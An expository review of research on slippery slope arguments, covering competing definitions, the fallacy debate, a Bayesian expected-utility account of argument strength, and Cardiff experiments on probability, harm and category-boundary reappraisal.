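# How people judge slippery slope arguments: Bayesian and psychological studies

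## What a slippery slope argument is, and why it was counted a fallacy

A slippery slope argument is an argument against a proposal on the ground that people who accept it will later accept a worse one. It is also called "the thin end of the wedge" or "the camel's nose", and is common in debates about medical ethics, law and public policy. Logic textbooks have traditionally listed it among the fallacies, arguments that may seem convincing but should not be. Since the mid-2000s the psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Mike Oaksford and Adam Corner have disputed this. They hold that some slippery slope arguments are strong and others weak, and that people's ratings broadly match this difference, rising when the predicted outcome is more likely or worse.

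Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, traces the idea to a 1910 logic book by Alfred Sidgwick, who called it the thin edge of the wedge objection. The phrase "slippery slope fallacy" is fairly recent. Walton searched Google's database of books and found no use of it in 1960 and a peak in the 1990s. Corner and Hahn (2007), in *Evaluating the Meta-Slope*, note that several philosophers had taken a kinder view of these arguments over the previous two decades, often citing real cases of gradual change.

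One reason for the softening is how much the examples differ. Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, compares three:

- If we allow gay marriage, people will in future want to marry their pets.
- If voluntary euthanasia becomes legal, there will be more cases of "medical murder".
- If the UK accepts voluntary ID cards, it will end up with compulsory ones.

All three arguments have the same form. Few people would believe the pets argument, although an American campaign group did put it forward. Corner finds the euthanasia argument more plausible, though it did not stop the Dutch government from legalising some forms of the practice. He thinks the ID-card prediction is extremely likely to come true, since a card may need to be compulsory to be of any use for security. He argues that weak examples do not make the whole form a fallacy, and that an argument is not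 good just because it persuades people. Argument strength is normative, meaning how far an argument should convince a reasonable person, while persuasiveness is descriptive, meaning how far it actually changes someone's attitude.

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, define the form by four parts:

1. a proposal, A, that is now up for decision;
2. a bad outcome, B, that people at present reject;
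3. the claim that once A goes ahead, people will come to see B more favourably;
4. the conclusion that, for this reason, A should not go ahead.

The third part separates a slippery slope argument from an ordinary argument from consequences. Someone might oppose legalising cannabis because more people would smoke and more would get lung disease. This is an ordinary argument from consequences, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind about lung disease. Someone else might say that legalisation would soften attitudes to harder drugs, so that a substance like cocaine might one day become legal too. This is a slippery slope argument, because it depends on people coming to accept what they now reject. The euthanasia example is borderline by this test, because its wording mentions a rise in the number of medical murders but no change in what people find acceptable.

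### The dispute over definition

In 1992, Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, sorted slippery slopes by what leads people from A to B. In a causal slope, one event causes the next. In a precedent slope, one decision obliges people to decide similar cases the same way later. A sorites slope depends on a vague word. It is named after the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, so a single grain ought to be a heap. A full slope combines all three with a shift in public opinion. Corner places his own definition closest to the precedent and sorites types.

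By 2015 Walton thought that his typology lacked a common core. He also objected that the four-part definition, which *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) had repeated, did not explain what drives people from A to B. His replacement describes someone who is considering the first of a series of actions. She can still stop early in the series, but she loses control somewhere in a grey zone whose edges nobody can specify, and from there the series continues to catastrophe. In Walton's example, a father, Bob, warns his daughter Alice not to try heroin even once, because addiction sets in at a point she cannot foresee.

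Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, replies that this is plain cause and effect, like pollution in a river killing the wildlife, because a person sliding into addiction does not come to think that each further dose is reasonable. He also objects that if Alice can still stop after the first dose, a warning against the first dose has no force. This second objection seems weaker, because someone who cannot tell when she will lose control has a reason not to start.

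Hinton thinks only the logical slippery slope deserves its own name. In this kind of argument, accepting A means giving up a principle that people need to argue against B. Since B is clearly undesirable, they should reject A. He tests the scheme on the claim that same-sex marriage opens the way to marriage with children, close relatives or animals. Same-sex marriage does break the old principle that marriage is between a man and a woman, but the objections to those other marriages never depended on that principle, so they still hold without it. The euthanasia argument, which uses the principle that doctors always try to preserve life, does better because Hinton finds each of its premises open to question but none obviously false. For instance, doctors already withhold some treatments from dying patients, so it is unclear whether they still follow the principle.

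Jefferson (2014), in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, counts both logical and empirical arguments as slippery slopes. Logical slopes concern what accepting A commits us to. Some rest on the claim that there is no morally relevant difference between A and B. Others rest on a chain of tiny steps with no obvious place to draw a line, and she regards these, taken alone, as invalid. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might do as well as one of 30, but it does not follow that all speeds are equally safe. Empirical slopes are predictions that A will in fact lead to B. The two kinds often mix in practice, because A may lead to B if people see them as alike, whether or not they are. Vague categories may make people more likely to see them that way.

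Jefferson also discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who asks why we should expect to lose the ability to tell A from B if we have it today. She answers that most slope arguments are about other people. For example, a gun owner may oppose registration because he fears it will help those who already want a ban, even if he doesn't expect to change his own mind.

As Corner and his co-authors define them, slippery slope arguments are empirical in Jefferson's sense, although they predict a change in what people accept. Hinton would presumably class most of them as ordinary arguments from consequences. The choice of definition affects what researchers can test. People can settle by reasoning alone whether accepting A removes the case against B, but a prediction can be more or less likely, so an argument that rests on one can be stronger or weaker.

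### The case for calling it a fallacy

In Hinton's summary of the fallacy view, the speaker claims that one thing follows from another, gives no evidence of how or why, and relies on an irrational fear of the catastrophe at the end. LaFollette (2005) makes a fuller case against slope arguments in *Living on a Slippery Slope*. He grants that some are sound, but thinks it prudent to avoid them in moral and political debate.

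LaFollette's main point is that people use slippery slope arguments when their evidence is weak. If someone proposes a speed limit of 90 miles an hour on American highways, an opponent can point to what happened to road deaths when the limit rose from 55 to 65. With figures like these, he says, nobody would bother with a slippery slope argument. The causal links in a slippery slope are also looser than in ordinary cases of cause and effect. A person who sets off explosives above a Swiss village kills the people below by avalanche, and it would be odd to call the explosion a first step on a slope. But the doctors who might one day kill patients without justification are not the doctors who helped the first patients to die, and the first group did not make the second do anything. Such links could at most show that A is *probably* wrong, yet speakers usually conclude that A is wrong.

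LaFollette thinks that slippery slope arguments with thin evidence persuade people through fear of change. One of his examples is an American preacher who argued in 1846 against freeing slaves because a black man might then become governor, and others might sit as legislators and judges. Another is Thomas Taylor, who in 1792 mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for the rights of women by arguing that animals would have to have rights next.

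This is a serious charge against the way people use slope arguments, but it is less damaging to the form itself. The preacher correctly predicted that black Americans would become governors, legislators and judges; his mistake was to think this terrible. The point about evidence also depends partly on labels, since LaFollette puts well-supported predictions into other classes before he judges what remains. And he accepts at least one slope argument as good advice, in which a counsellor tells a recovering alcoholic not to have even one drink at an office party because each drink will make the next more likely.

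### Broken rules or weak content

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a joint attempt by two parties to resolve a difference of opinion. It sets out ten rules for doing this reasonably, and counts any move in the discussion that breaks a rule as a fallacy. For example, speakers must defend a standpoint when asked to, and must not attack a standpoint that the other side never took.

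Stancu (2024), in *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live*, explains that a bad slippery slope argument breaks the "argument scheme rule", which requires speakers to defend their standpoints with suitable patterns of argument and apply them correctly. Pointing to a bad consequence is a suitable way to oppose a proposal, but a speaker who gives no reason to expect the consequence applies the pattern incorrectly. On this view, the same prediction can be a fallacy in one exchange and acceptable in another where the speaker gives a reason.

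Walton, whose work is close to this tradition, illustrates the idea's appeal with an example. In February 2015 Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people. Opponents called this the first step towards designer babies. *The Economist* answered that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton calls the exchange a stalemate. The opponents have the burden of proof, meaning they must supply the next reason, until they fill in the missing steps.

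Corner argues that rules of procedure cannot determine how good those steps have to be. A speaker fails to meet a burden of proof only because the reasons offered are too weak, so somebody must judge their strength first, and cannot then use the unmet burden to explain why they are weak. Similarly, court rules exclude confessions that the police obtained under duress, but somebody must still weigh the evidence they allow.

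Corner supports this with two short dialogues. In one, a speaker says that God exists because the Bible says so and the Bible is the word of God. In the other, a speaker says that electrons exist because we can see tracks in a cloud chamber (a device that makes the paths of particles visible) and such tracks are signatures of electrons. Both arguments are circular and make the same moves, yet the electron argument seems clearly better. It is hard to see which rule of conduct could tell them apart.

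The rules still have a use despite the objection. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) say in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that procedure and content each need a theory, because if one side of a debate silences the other by force, the strongest argument may never come up.

Stancu proposes using pragma-dialectics to identify slope fallacies and a "soft" Bayesian approach to explain why some listeners find them persuasive. A strict Bayesian takes probability theory as the standard for how people ought to reason. A soft Bayesian starts from how people do reason, biases included, and uses probability as a convenient language for describing it. The soft version therefore gives up the claim about how people *ought* to judge. Stancu relies on the rules of discussion for that, and Corner's objection applies to those rules. For example, Stancu counts the one-sentence euthanasia argument as a fallacy.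 The sentence lacks a supporting reason, but we can infer little from that about whether the prediction is a good one.

### Degrees of belief, conditional probability and utility

Hahn, Oaksford and Corner judge an argument's content directly using Bayesian probability, which describes how new evidence should change a belief. In 2006, Corner and colleagues described a fallacy as a probabilistically weak argument, which makes weakness a matter of degree.

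The starting point is a *degree of belief*, a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that describes a person's confidence. The number need not come from a count, so people can assign one to a one-off question, such as whether Oswald killed Kennedy. Most slope arguments are about one-off events. A common complaint is that nobody's beliefs are that exact. Hahn and Oaksford answer that the scale can be as coarse as the problem allows, and that five steps from "very unlikely" to "almost certain" may be enough.

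People can hold different degrees of belief in the same claim, but each person's degrees of belief must be consistent with one another. Corner imagines someone who believes to degree 0.51 that it is raining and to the same degree that it is not. If she bets accordingly, she stakes 51p on each, £1.02 in all, and gets back £1.00 whatever the weather. She is certain to lose 2p, a sign that her beliefs are inconsistent.

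A *conditional probability* is how likely one thing is, supposing that another is true. For example, you might think rain is as likely as not, but much more likely once you see drops of water on the window. A slope argument concerns P(B|A), the probability of the feared outcome B if people accept the proposal A. Hahn and Oaksford suggest that legalising cocaine is more likely to increase heroin use than legalising cannabis is, and that the cocaine argument is stronger for that reason. But a high P(B|A) is not enough, because B might be just as likely if people reject A. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh's definition, which Walton quotes, therefore requires that A materially increase the probability of B.

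*Utility* is how good or bad an outcome is for the person deciding. An offer of £100 to mow the lawn is a better argument for mowing it than an offer of £10, if both offers are equally reliable. The same holds for harms. If legalising cannabis were equally likely to increase heroin use and reggae listening, most people would see only the increase in heroin use as a reason not to legalise it.

Both quantities depend on who is judging, so two reasonable people can disagree about the same slope argument. For example, a gun owner and a supporter of a gun ban may agree exactly on how likely registration is to lead to a ban, but that likelihood gives the gun owner a reason to oppose registration and the supporter of the ban a reason to vote for it.

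## The Bayesian account: strength depends on probability and harm

Most arguments on the traditional list of fallacies are about facts, such as the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. A slippery slope argument recommends a decision, so Corner and colleagues consider utility as well as probability in their 2006 conference paper.

These psychologists combine the two using Bayesian decision theory, under which people should choose the option with the highest *expected utility*. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

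### The decision rule

Suppose that accepting A brings some benefit and that B would do some harm, with both measured on the same scale. People who accept A get the benefit but run a risk, P(B|A), of suffering the harm. People who reject A give up the benefit, and B may still happen for other reasons, with probability P(B|not A). So:

- expected utility of accepting A = benefit of A − P(B|A) × harm of B
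- expected utility of rejecting A = 0 − P(B|not A) × harm of B

Rejecting A is better when the second figure is higher than the first. Rearranging the terms gives a rule for when to oppose A:

[P(B|A) − P(B|not A)] × harm of B > benefit of A

The left-hand side is the expected harm that accepting A *adds*. The larger this added harm, the stronger the slippery slope argument, though a large enough benefit can outweigh even a strong argument.

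Suppose that A has a benefit of 10, B has a harm of 200, and B has a 0.05 chance of happening even if people reject A. If accepting A raises that chance to 0.15, it adds 0.10 × 200 = 20 units of expected harm. This is more than the benefit, so people should oppose A. If accepting A raises the chance only to 0.08, it adds 0.03 × 200 = 6 units, and people should accept A. Someone who used P(B|A) alone in the second case would calculate 0.08 × 200 = 16 and wrongly oppose A, because 10 of those 16 units would be expected even if people rejected A.

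Corner and his co-authors usually write only P(B|A). The psychologists Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak later suggested using the difference between P(B|A) and P(B|not A). The two measures are close when B is very unlikely without A. But if a government is determined to introduce compulsory ID cards, for instance, they are very likely to follow a voluntary scheme and would probably come without one too, so this is a poor reason to oppose the voluntary scheme.

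The psychologists also say little about the benefit of A, which is central to how lawyers pose the problem. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) imagines someone who thinks A is a fairly good idea but fears it will lead others to support B. This person has to choose between A's immediate benefits and guarding against B.

Because the rule multiplies probability by harm, a very bad outcome can justify caution even when it is unlikely. If the harm in the example were 20,000 instead of 200, people should oppose A when it raises the chance of B by more than one in 2,000. But a terrible outcome alone does not make an argument strong. Hahn and Oaksford find it weak to argue against a ban on automatic weapons on the grounds that it would be the first step towards a communist state, because such a chain of events seems so unlikely.

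However, the rule takes each person's utilities as given, so someone who dreads communism enough could oppose the ban without being inconsistent, even if the dread is misplaced.

### The euthanasia and ID-card studies

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, at Cardiff University, tested whether people's ratings follow the two main parts of the rule. In the first study, which appears in both the 2006 paper and Corner's 2008 thesis, 60 psychology students each read four short scenarios. One was about legalising euthanasia and another about ID cards. The other two covered more mundane subjects, the supply of newspapers to a small shop and an end to postal deliveries at houses with vicious dogs. Each scenario finished with a slippery slope argument, which the students rated from 0 (unconvincing) to 10 (very convincing).

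The researchers wrote four versions of every scenario, making the feared outcome either likely or unlikely, and either very bad or less bad. Each student saw one version per topic and met each of the four combinations once. They could not compare two versions of the same argument, which made it harder to guess what the study was about. The euthanasia versions differed as follows:

| | Very bad outcome: more cases of "medical murder" | Less bad outcome: other patients feel their lives are worth less |
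|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | The British Medical Association warns that it will be difficult to write clear guidelines for doctors. | The Association warns that terminally ill patients may start to see their lives this way. |
| **Unlikely** | The Association expects very clear and strict guidelines, and doctors who break them will lose their licence. | The Association reports that most patients are unconcerned about euthanasia in hospitals. |

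The students gave higher ratings when the outcome was likely (F = 22.26) and when it was very bad (F = 28.71). The F statistic compares the differences between conditions with the scatter within them, and in a study of this size chance alone would rarely produce a value above about 4. Arguments with a likely and very bad outcome scored highest, and those with an unlikely and less bad outcome scored lowest. The two mixed versions scored in between and did not differ reliably from each other, as the researchers had expected.

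Corner's thesis reports three further studies with the same design and some new topics. In two of them, an argument about genetically modified crops replaced the one about dogs. In the last, an argument about cloning replaced the one about newspapers, and the participants were sixth-formers, pupils of about 16 to 18, from four colleges in south-east Wales. The table gives the average difference in rating that each factor made, in points on the 0 to 10 scale:

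| Participants | Likely compared with unlikely | Very bad compared with less bad |
|---|---|---|
| 60 students | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| 76 students | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| 80 students | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| 97 sixth-formers | +1.2 | +0.8 |

When Corner pooled the ratings of all 313 people, the effects of probability (F = 101.11) and harm (F = 85.37) were both very clear. They were moderate in size, at about one point on the scale. In the first study, probability accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings and harm for about 11%, after Corner adjusted for some students rating everything higher than others did.

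In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011), Corner and colleagues describe a "robust effect of probability" in their first experiment. They make no similar claim about harm in their summary, so the article strengthens the evidence only for the role of probability.

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation*, also present experiments on slippery slope arguments and two other supposed fallacies. It is unclear whether their slope data are separate from those in the 2006 paper. Corner, in a thesis written a year after the article, still describes its studies as the first empirical demonstration that ratings of slope arguments vary predictably. This suggests that the 2006 and 2007 data overlap, so it seems safer not to count the 2007 data as independent evidence.

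### Do people multiply?

Decision theory multiplies the probability of an outcome by its harm, so it predicts that both factors matter and that a change in probability matters more when the outcome is worse. Raising the chance of B from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 20 units of expected harm if B has a harm of 100, but only 4 if B has a harm of 20. The difference in strength between the likely and unlikely versions of an argument should therefore be larger for very bad outcomes, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

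The first study showed a trend in this direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance. The 2006 paper attributed this to low statistical power (too few participants to detect the interaction) and mentioned that later work had found it. But Corner also found no interaction when he pooled the data from all 313 participants, and he accepts that low power may not be the explanation.

Only the study of sixth-formers found a significant interaction between probability and harm, and its direction was the opposite of what decision theory predicts. Making the outcome likely raised ratings by 0.66 points when the outcome was very bad, and by 1.48 points when it was less bad. Corner does not discuss the direction, but he suggests that the new mix of topics might explain the result, or that sixth-formers paid closer attention because they had never taken part in a psychology experiment.

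This doesn't refute the theory, because a rating from 0 to 10 is not a direct measure of expected harm. People may run out of room near the top of the scale. They may also respond to proportions, so that doubling the expected harm always adds the same number of points. Doubling the probability would then add the same number of points whether the outcome is mild or terrible, so the ratings would show no interaction even if people multiplied probability by harm perfectly.

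But the results fit a much simpler habit equally well. A person might add to the rating if the outcome sounds likely and add more if it sounds very bad, without multiplying probability by harm. So the evidence supports the claim that people use the two factors decision theory says they should, but it doesn't establish that they combine them as the theory requires.

The studies also left two parts of the rule untested because they did not vary them. The scenarios left out how likely the feared outcome would be if people rejected the proposal, and the proposal's benefit was the same in every version of the euthanasia scenario.

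### From ratings to attitudes

People might call an argument strong without changing their minds. To check this, Corner asked 80 students to rate how good or bad it would be to introduce ID cards in the UK, again from 0 to 10. After some unrelated tasks, each student read one of two arguments against voluntary cards and gave their opinion a second time.

In the strong version, a further law would make it an offence not to carry a card, with a fine of £1,000. A government legal adviser said this law would be difficult to oppose once voluntary cards were in place, because the House of Lords supported compulsory ID. In the weak version, the further law would also make cards compulsory, but people who could not show one to the police would have 28 days to bring it to a station. The adviser expected strong opposition in the Lords.

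Support for ID cards fell by an average of 1.25 points after the strong argument and 0.25 after the weak one, a statistically significant difference. The argument that should be more convincing under decision theory therefore also persuaded people more, at least on this topic and within one session.

Corner's strong argument differed from his weak one in both probability and harm, so we can't tell which of them changed the students' minds. He nevertheless presents the result as a clear effect of probability. Such evidence would be useful because earlier persuasion research was mixed, with some studies finding that only the badness of an outcome mattered. An experiment with all four combinations of high and low probability and harm could have separated the two effects.

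### How many of the arguments are slippery slopes?

By Corner's definition, a slippery slope argument predicts that people will come to accept something they now reject. Several of the "less bad" outcomes do not fit this definition. If legal euthanasia made other patients feel that their lives were worth less, this would be a harm, but people would not have come to accept it. In the less bad version of the argument about modified crops, shoppers get used to perfect fruit and vegetables and throw more food away, which is also an ordinary bad consequence. In the very bad version, scientists go on to modify the DNA of animals and humans without any checks, which is much closer to a slippery slope.

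In these topics, making the outcome very bad instead of less bad often also turned an ordinary argument from consequences into something more like a slippery slope. This difference could explain some of the effect of harm. People may find slopes more worrying than other side effects, or more familiar as arguments against euthanasia and genetic engineering. The ID-card texts from the attitude study are better matched, since both predict compulsory cards and differ mainly in how harsh the rules are.

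The theory's early examples are loose in the same way. One is the claim that legal cannabis will increase the use of harder drugs. Stancu observes that this claim relies on one drug leading users to another, not on a change in public attitudes.

This matters less for the decision rule, which covers any argument that warns of a bad consequence, than for the claim that the experiments vindicate slippery slope arguments in particular. Varying the probability is also a better test here than varying the harm, because it kept the feared outcome the same. But the euthanasia texts and others used experts or officials to say how likely the outcome was, so the ratings may partly reflect trust in those sources.

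### Enoch's argument against using slope arguments

In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, the legal philosopher David Enoch (2001) accepts that some slippery slope arguments are good but argues that we should avoid them anyway. He explains that these arguments depend on our being not very good at drawing distinctions and then acting on them. A warning that A will lead to B is reasonable if and only if we would fail to keep the two apart.

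To tell good slope arguments from bad ones, we therefore have to know which distinctions we can keep to. But separating those from the ones we can't keep to is also difficult, and Enoch expects us to fail at that too. He concludes that we should not use any slope arguments, because using good ones will lead us to use bad ones.

This is a slippery slope argument about slippery slope arguments, and its conclusion rules out using it. Enoch knows this, and his point is that such arguments can be turned against themselves. We can also apply the decision rule to it, with A as the use of good slope arguments and B as the use of bad ones. People already use plenty of bad slope arguments, so we should count only the additional ones they would use because of the good ones. Enoch's conclusion holds only if the harm from these additional bad arguments outweighs the benefit of the good ones, which can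 warn people of real dangers.

Corner argues in his thesis, as he and Hahn did in 2007, that the evidence is against Enoch. He says people in the Cardiff studies consistently distinguished strong slope arguments from weak ones without difficulty, and did so on grounds in line with decision theory. If people can make the distinction, there seems to be no reason to give up the good arguments along with the bad.

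The studies count against the idea that people are hopeless at judging slippery slope arguments. But the claim that people have "no difficulty" is too strong, because average ratings differed by about one point, which could happen even if many individuals often got it wrong. The scenarios also made the task easier than in real debates, because they often included an expert's view of how likely the outcome was. Enoch's worry is about cases where people have to estimate that likelihood themselves.

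Another problem is that each participant rated four arguments in one sitting, while Enoch predicts what will happen as people keep using slope arguments. Enoch can agree that people now rate strong slope arguments above weak ones and still expect them to become less careful with practice. Similarly, someone who fears that legal euthanasia will lead to medical murder can agree that doctors know the difference today.

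He would need to explain why practice should make people worse at this, when it might equally make them better. A direct test would have one group regularly read or make good slope arguments for several months while another group did not, then compare how convincing each group found weak slope arguments.

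## The category account: how one accepted case makes the next more likely

The decision rule requires a value for P(B|A) but doesn't provide one. In the euthanasia and ID-card studies, an expert or official often supplied it. In 2006, Corner and colleagues suggested that in many slippery slopes this value depends on how people categorize things. When people accept A, they stretch their idea of what is acceptable, and B may then fall inside it. The psychologists call this *category boundary reappraisal*.

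### From one underweight dog to the next

Few everyday concepts have exact definitions, so people rely heavily on the cases they already know. Suppose you know only that a 5 kg dog is underweight and a 15 kg dog is overweight. You would have little idea how to classify a 10.5 kg dog. If you then learn that a 10 kg dog counts as underweight, you will probably conclude that the 10.5 kg dog does too. This influence of known cases on how people classify a new, similar one is called an *exemplar effect*. The process can then repeat, with the 10.5 kg dog serving as a known case for judging an 11 kg dog.

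In a slippery slope argument, the category is usually something like "acceptable medical practice" or "drugs that should be legal". A is a borderline case, and once people accept A as a member of the category, B resembles an existing member.

Psychologists have turned this idea into mathematical models, and Robert Nosofsky developed one of the best known in the 1980s. A simple version has two steps:

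- similarity of two cases = exp(−c × distance between them)
- chance of admission = summed similarity to the admitted cases ÷ summed similarity to all the decided cases

Two identical cases have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as cases get further apart. The constant c sets how fast it falls. A new case is likely to be judged to belong to the category if most of the cases closest to it were.

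### The Finnish land study

Corner and colleagues tested the idea with an invented story about Finland. The government protects land as an Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty if it has an unusually high number of large animal species, and nobody may build on protected land. The government has refused this status to places with 114 and 149 species and granted it to places with 224 and 259. It has not yet decided on the target, a place with 179 species.

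The researchers varied the number of species in one further place, which had either 194 or 218. The table illustrates the model applied to the target, with c set at 0.1. The researchers did not fit such a model to their data.

| Decisions so far | Similarity to admitted places | Similarity to refused places | Chance that the target gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.18 |
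| The government also admits a place with 218 species | 0.032 | 0.051 | 0.38 |
| The government instead admits a place with 194 species | 0.235 | 0.051 | 0.82 |

Refusing the new place would also affect the target's chance, because it would add a refused neighbour. If the government refused the place with 194 species, the target's chance would drop to 0.04. The decision rule uses the difference that accepting A makes, which is 0.78 for the place with 194 species and 0.24 for the one with 218. An argument against admitting the place with 194 species should therefore be much stronger than one against admitting the place with 218.

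Sixty Cardiff students took part, in four groups of 15. Two groups learned that the government had admitted the new place, then decided whether it should also admit the target. Eleven of the 15 students admitted the target when the new place had 194 species, and none did when it had 218.

The other two groups rated a slippery slope argument from 0 to 10. In their version, the government had not yet decided on the new place. The Finnish Housing Association, which wants land for homes, did not much mind losing the new place but argued that losing it would lead to losing the target too. The average rating was 4.0 when the new place had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. The difference was statistically significant, but even the higher average was below the middle of the scale.

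This is a cleaner test than the euthanasia scenarios, because B is the same place in both versions and no expert gives an opinion on how likely it is. But no group judged the target from the original four decisions alone, so the study shows that a close precedent has more effect than a distant one, but not whether the distant one has any effect.

Instead of comparing similarities, the students may simply have drawn a line halfway between the refused place with the most species and the admitted place with the fewest. This puts the line at 183.5 species in one version and 171.5 in the other, so the target, with 179, fails in the first and passes in the second. The illustrative model predicts that about 6 of 15 students would admit the target after the place with 218 species. None did, which looks more like a cut-off, though a larger c would bring the model's prediction closer to that result.

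More importantly, the boundary itself may not have moved. The students were working out where an imaginary government drew its line, and they learned more about it from each new decision. This is closer to a citizen guessing what Parliament will allow next than to the change in moral outlook that people predict when they make a slippery slope argument.

### Changing one person's mind

In that study, different students saw the two versions, so it could not test whether anyone would change their mind. Corner addressed this in his thesis by having 40 more students each classify the target twice. Most rejected the target after learning that the place with 218 species was eligible for protection. They then learned that the place with 194 species was eligible too, and half of the students admitted the target, a significant shift.

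The few students who first said yes all said yes again. Corner takes this as evidence that people were not changing their answers just because he had asked twice. The result rules out random switching, but some students may have guessed that the new information was supposed to change their answer. A comparison group given an irrelevant second case, such as a place with 240 species, would have helped to check this.

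Half the students still rejected the target, but Corner does not consider this a problem. Slippery slope arguments usually concern risks, and a law can change without everyone changing their mind. If the country was already split 45 to 55 on legalising cocaine, a small shift in opinion after cannabis was legalised could be enough to change the law.

### The Sotherby Island study

Real slippery slope arguments are rarely about things that people can count, so Corner tested 52 students in another study, about crimes on the fictional Sotherby Island. The islanders sort every crime into one of two categories, a lower one punished by less than 20 years in prison and a higher one punished by 20 years or more. Burglary and arson are in the lower category, and manslaughter, rape and murder are in the higher one.

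They have yet to decide on two more crimes, A and B. A was assault with a knife for one group of students and assault without a weapon for the other, while B was always assault with a gun. The students read an argument that if A went into the lower category, B would follow, so A should go into the higher one. They rated how convincing, persuasive and strong the argument was, and Corner averaged the three ratings because they were closely related. The average was 5.02 for the similar crimes (knife and gun) and 2.66 for the dissimilar ones (no weapon and gun).

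The students then learned that the islanders had put A in the lower category after all, and rated from 0 to 10 whether B should be put there too. The average rating was 5.18 for the similar crimes and 3.80 for the dissimilar ones. Similarity therefore affected both judgements, and this time the students had no numbers of species to compare.

In the third experiment of Corner and colleagues' 2011 article, people's confidence in their categorisation predicted how strong they found the argument, and the link depended on how similar A and B were. This is a more direct test of the proposed mechanism than comparing group averages, but it is still a correlation. In the thesis version, the students rated the argument before they classified B, so some may have tried to keep their second answer consistent with their first.

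### A problem with changing A

Both studies varied how similar A was to B by changing A. This also changes how good A is in its own right, which the decision rule counts separately as the benefit of accepting A.

In the land study, a place with 218 species deserves protection more than one with 194, so an argument against protecting it should be weaker even if protecting it would lead to nothing further. On Sotherby Island, the argument's conclusion is that A deserves at least 20 years in prison, which many people would accept more easily for a knife attack than for an unarmed one. Corner told the students to ignore their real-life moral views, but it is hard to know how well they managed. The argument ratings differed by 2.4 points and the classification ratings by only 1.4, as we might expect if the students were also reacting to the conclusion.

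The classification results don't have this problem, because students in both groups judged the same B. For the argument ratings, a better test would keep A and B fixed and change the decisions around them. Suppose the Finnish government had also refused a place with 170 species. In the illustrative model, the target's chance of admission after the place with 194 was admitted would then be 0.34 instead of 0.82. If people judge the argument by similarity to decided cases, they should find it much weaker.

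### Which similarities count?

Jiménez-Leal and Gaviria (2013), in *Similarity, causality and argumentation*, asked whether people care more about some shared features than others, since two things can be alike in many ways that have no bearing on how we should treat them. They had 132 university students read about a new drug and a new fertiliser that a government agency might allow. A table compared each with a banned substance on four features. In one version, the new fertiliser, Soilex, matched the banned one, Polenoy, in dose and in its high concentration of nitric acid, but not in how well it dissolved or how farmers spread it.

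An official then argued against Soilex on the ground that allowing it would mean having to allow Polenoy as well. The researchers varied how many features matched, and whether the matches included the one most relevant to a ban. For the fertiliser this was nitric acid, which all 20 people in a separate group had picked as the most important feature. The table shows the average ratings on a 10-point scale:

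| Matching features | Drugs, key feature matches | Drugs, key feature differs | Fertilisers, key feature matches | Fertilisers, key feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.29 | 3.03 | 4.91 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 6.14 | 5.17 | 5.72 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 6.15 | 3.40 | 5.35 | 2.15 |

Overall, arguments were more convincing when the key feature matched, by about 2.1 points for drugs and 1.1 for fertilisers. Extra matches had a less consistent effect. A second match raised ratings in every column, but a third added little or nothing when the key feature matched and lowered ratings sharply when it didn't.

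That drop makes sense, although a simple count of shared features would predict the opposite. When the fertilisers share three features but not the key one, they differ only in nitric acid, which is also the best reason for the ban. The agency then has an obvious reason to treat them differently, and it is hard to see why allowing Soilex would commit it to allowing Polenoy.

Jiménez-Leal and Gaviria's paper is inconsistent in two places, so we should treat the details with caution. They write that, for fertilisers, the key feature made the most difference when only one feature matched, but by their own averages it made the most difference when three matched. The three group sizes they give add up to 122 students, not 132. Their design also changes A, because a new fertiliser that is high in nitric acid is a worse product whether or not Polenoy ever returns.

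They say the earlier work defined its cases by numbers on a single dimension, and they present their study partly as a remedy. That description fits the land study but not the wording of the Sotherby Island study in Corner's thesis, where the only numbers are in the names of the two sentencing categories. The crimes are described in words, so nobody could calculate how far a knife attack or a gun attack is from a 20-year threshold. Their stronger point is that the earlier studies did not separate relevant similarities from irrelevant ones.

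Rai and Holyoak added a condition in 2014, that B must be worse than A. If A and B are equally good, a person who is happy with A has no reason to fear B. This creates a tension in the category account, because the more alike two cases are, the less one can be worse than the other. A strong slippery slope argument needs a B that people would classify with A but that does considerably more harm.

A series of small steps can lead the government to protect a place that almost nobody would have admitted at the start. In the illustrative model, a place with 164 species has a 0.01 chance of protection after the original four decisions. The chance rises to 0.19 once the government admits the place with 194 species, and to 0.55 once it admits the target as well. The speaker has to make every step plausible, because the probabilities multiply. After the place with 194 species is admitted, the chance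 that the target and then the place with 164 species both get in is about 0.82 × 0.55, or 0.45.

Rai and Holyoak also extended the account to charges of hypocrisy. Calling someone a hypocrite for condemning one act and excusing another implies that the two acts belong in the same category. If the accused person sees a relevant difference between the acts, the two sides may disagree about the category without either being dishonest.

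### Do real slopes slip?

The studies give reasonable support to the claim that people use similarity to judge slippery slope arguments. Corner also makes a claim about the world, that "some slopes really are slippery". People could be wrong to judge arguments this way if accepting A seldom made B more likely in practice.

Corner's main evidence is that exemplar effects are common in classification experiments, including his own with 40 students. These effects make slipping possible, but the students were sorting imaginary places and had nothing to lose by admitting one more to a category. Voters and legislators often have strong reasons to stop at A, and opponents who will remind them of the danger.

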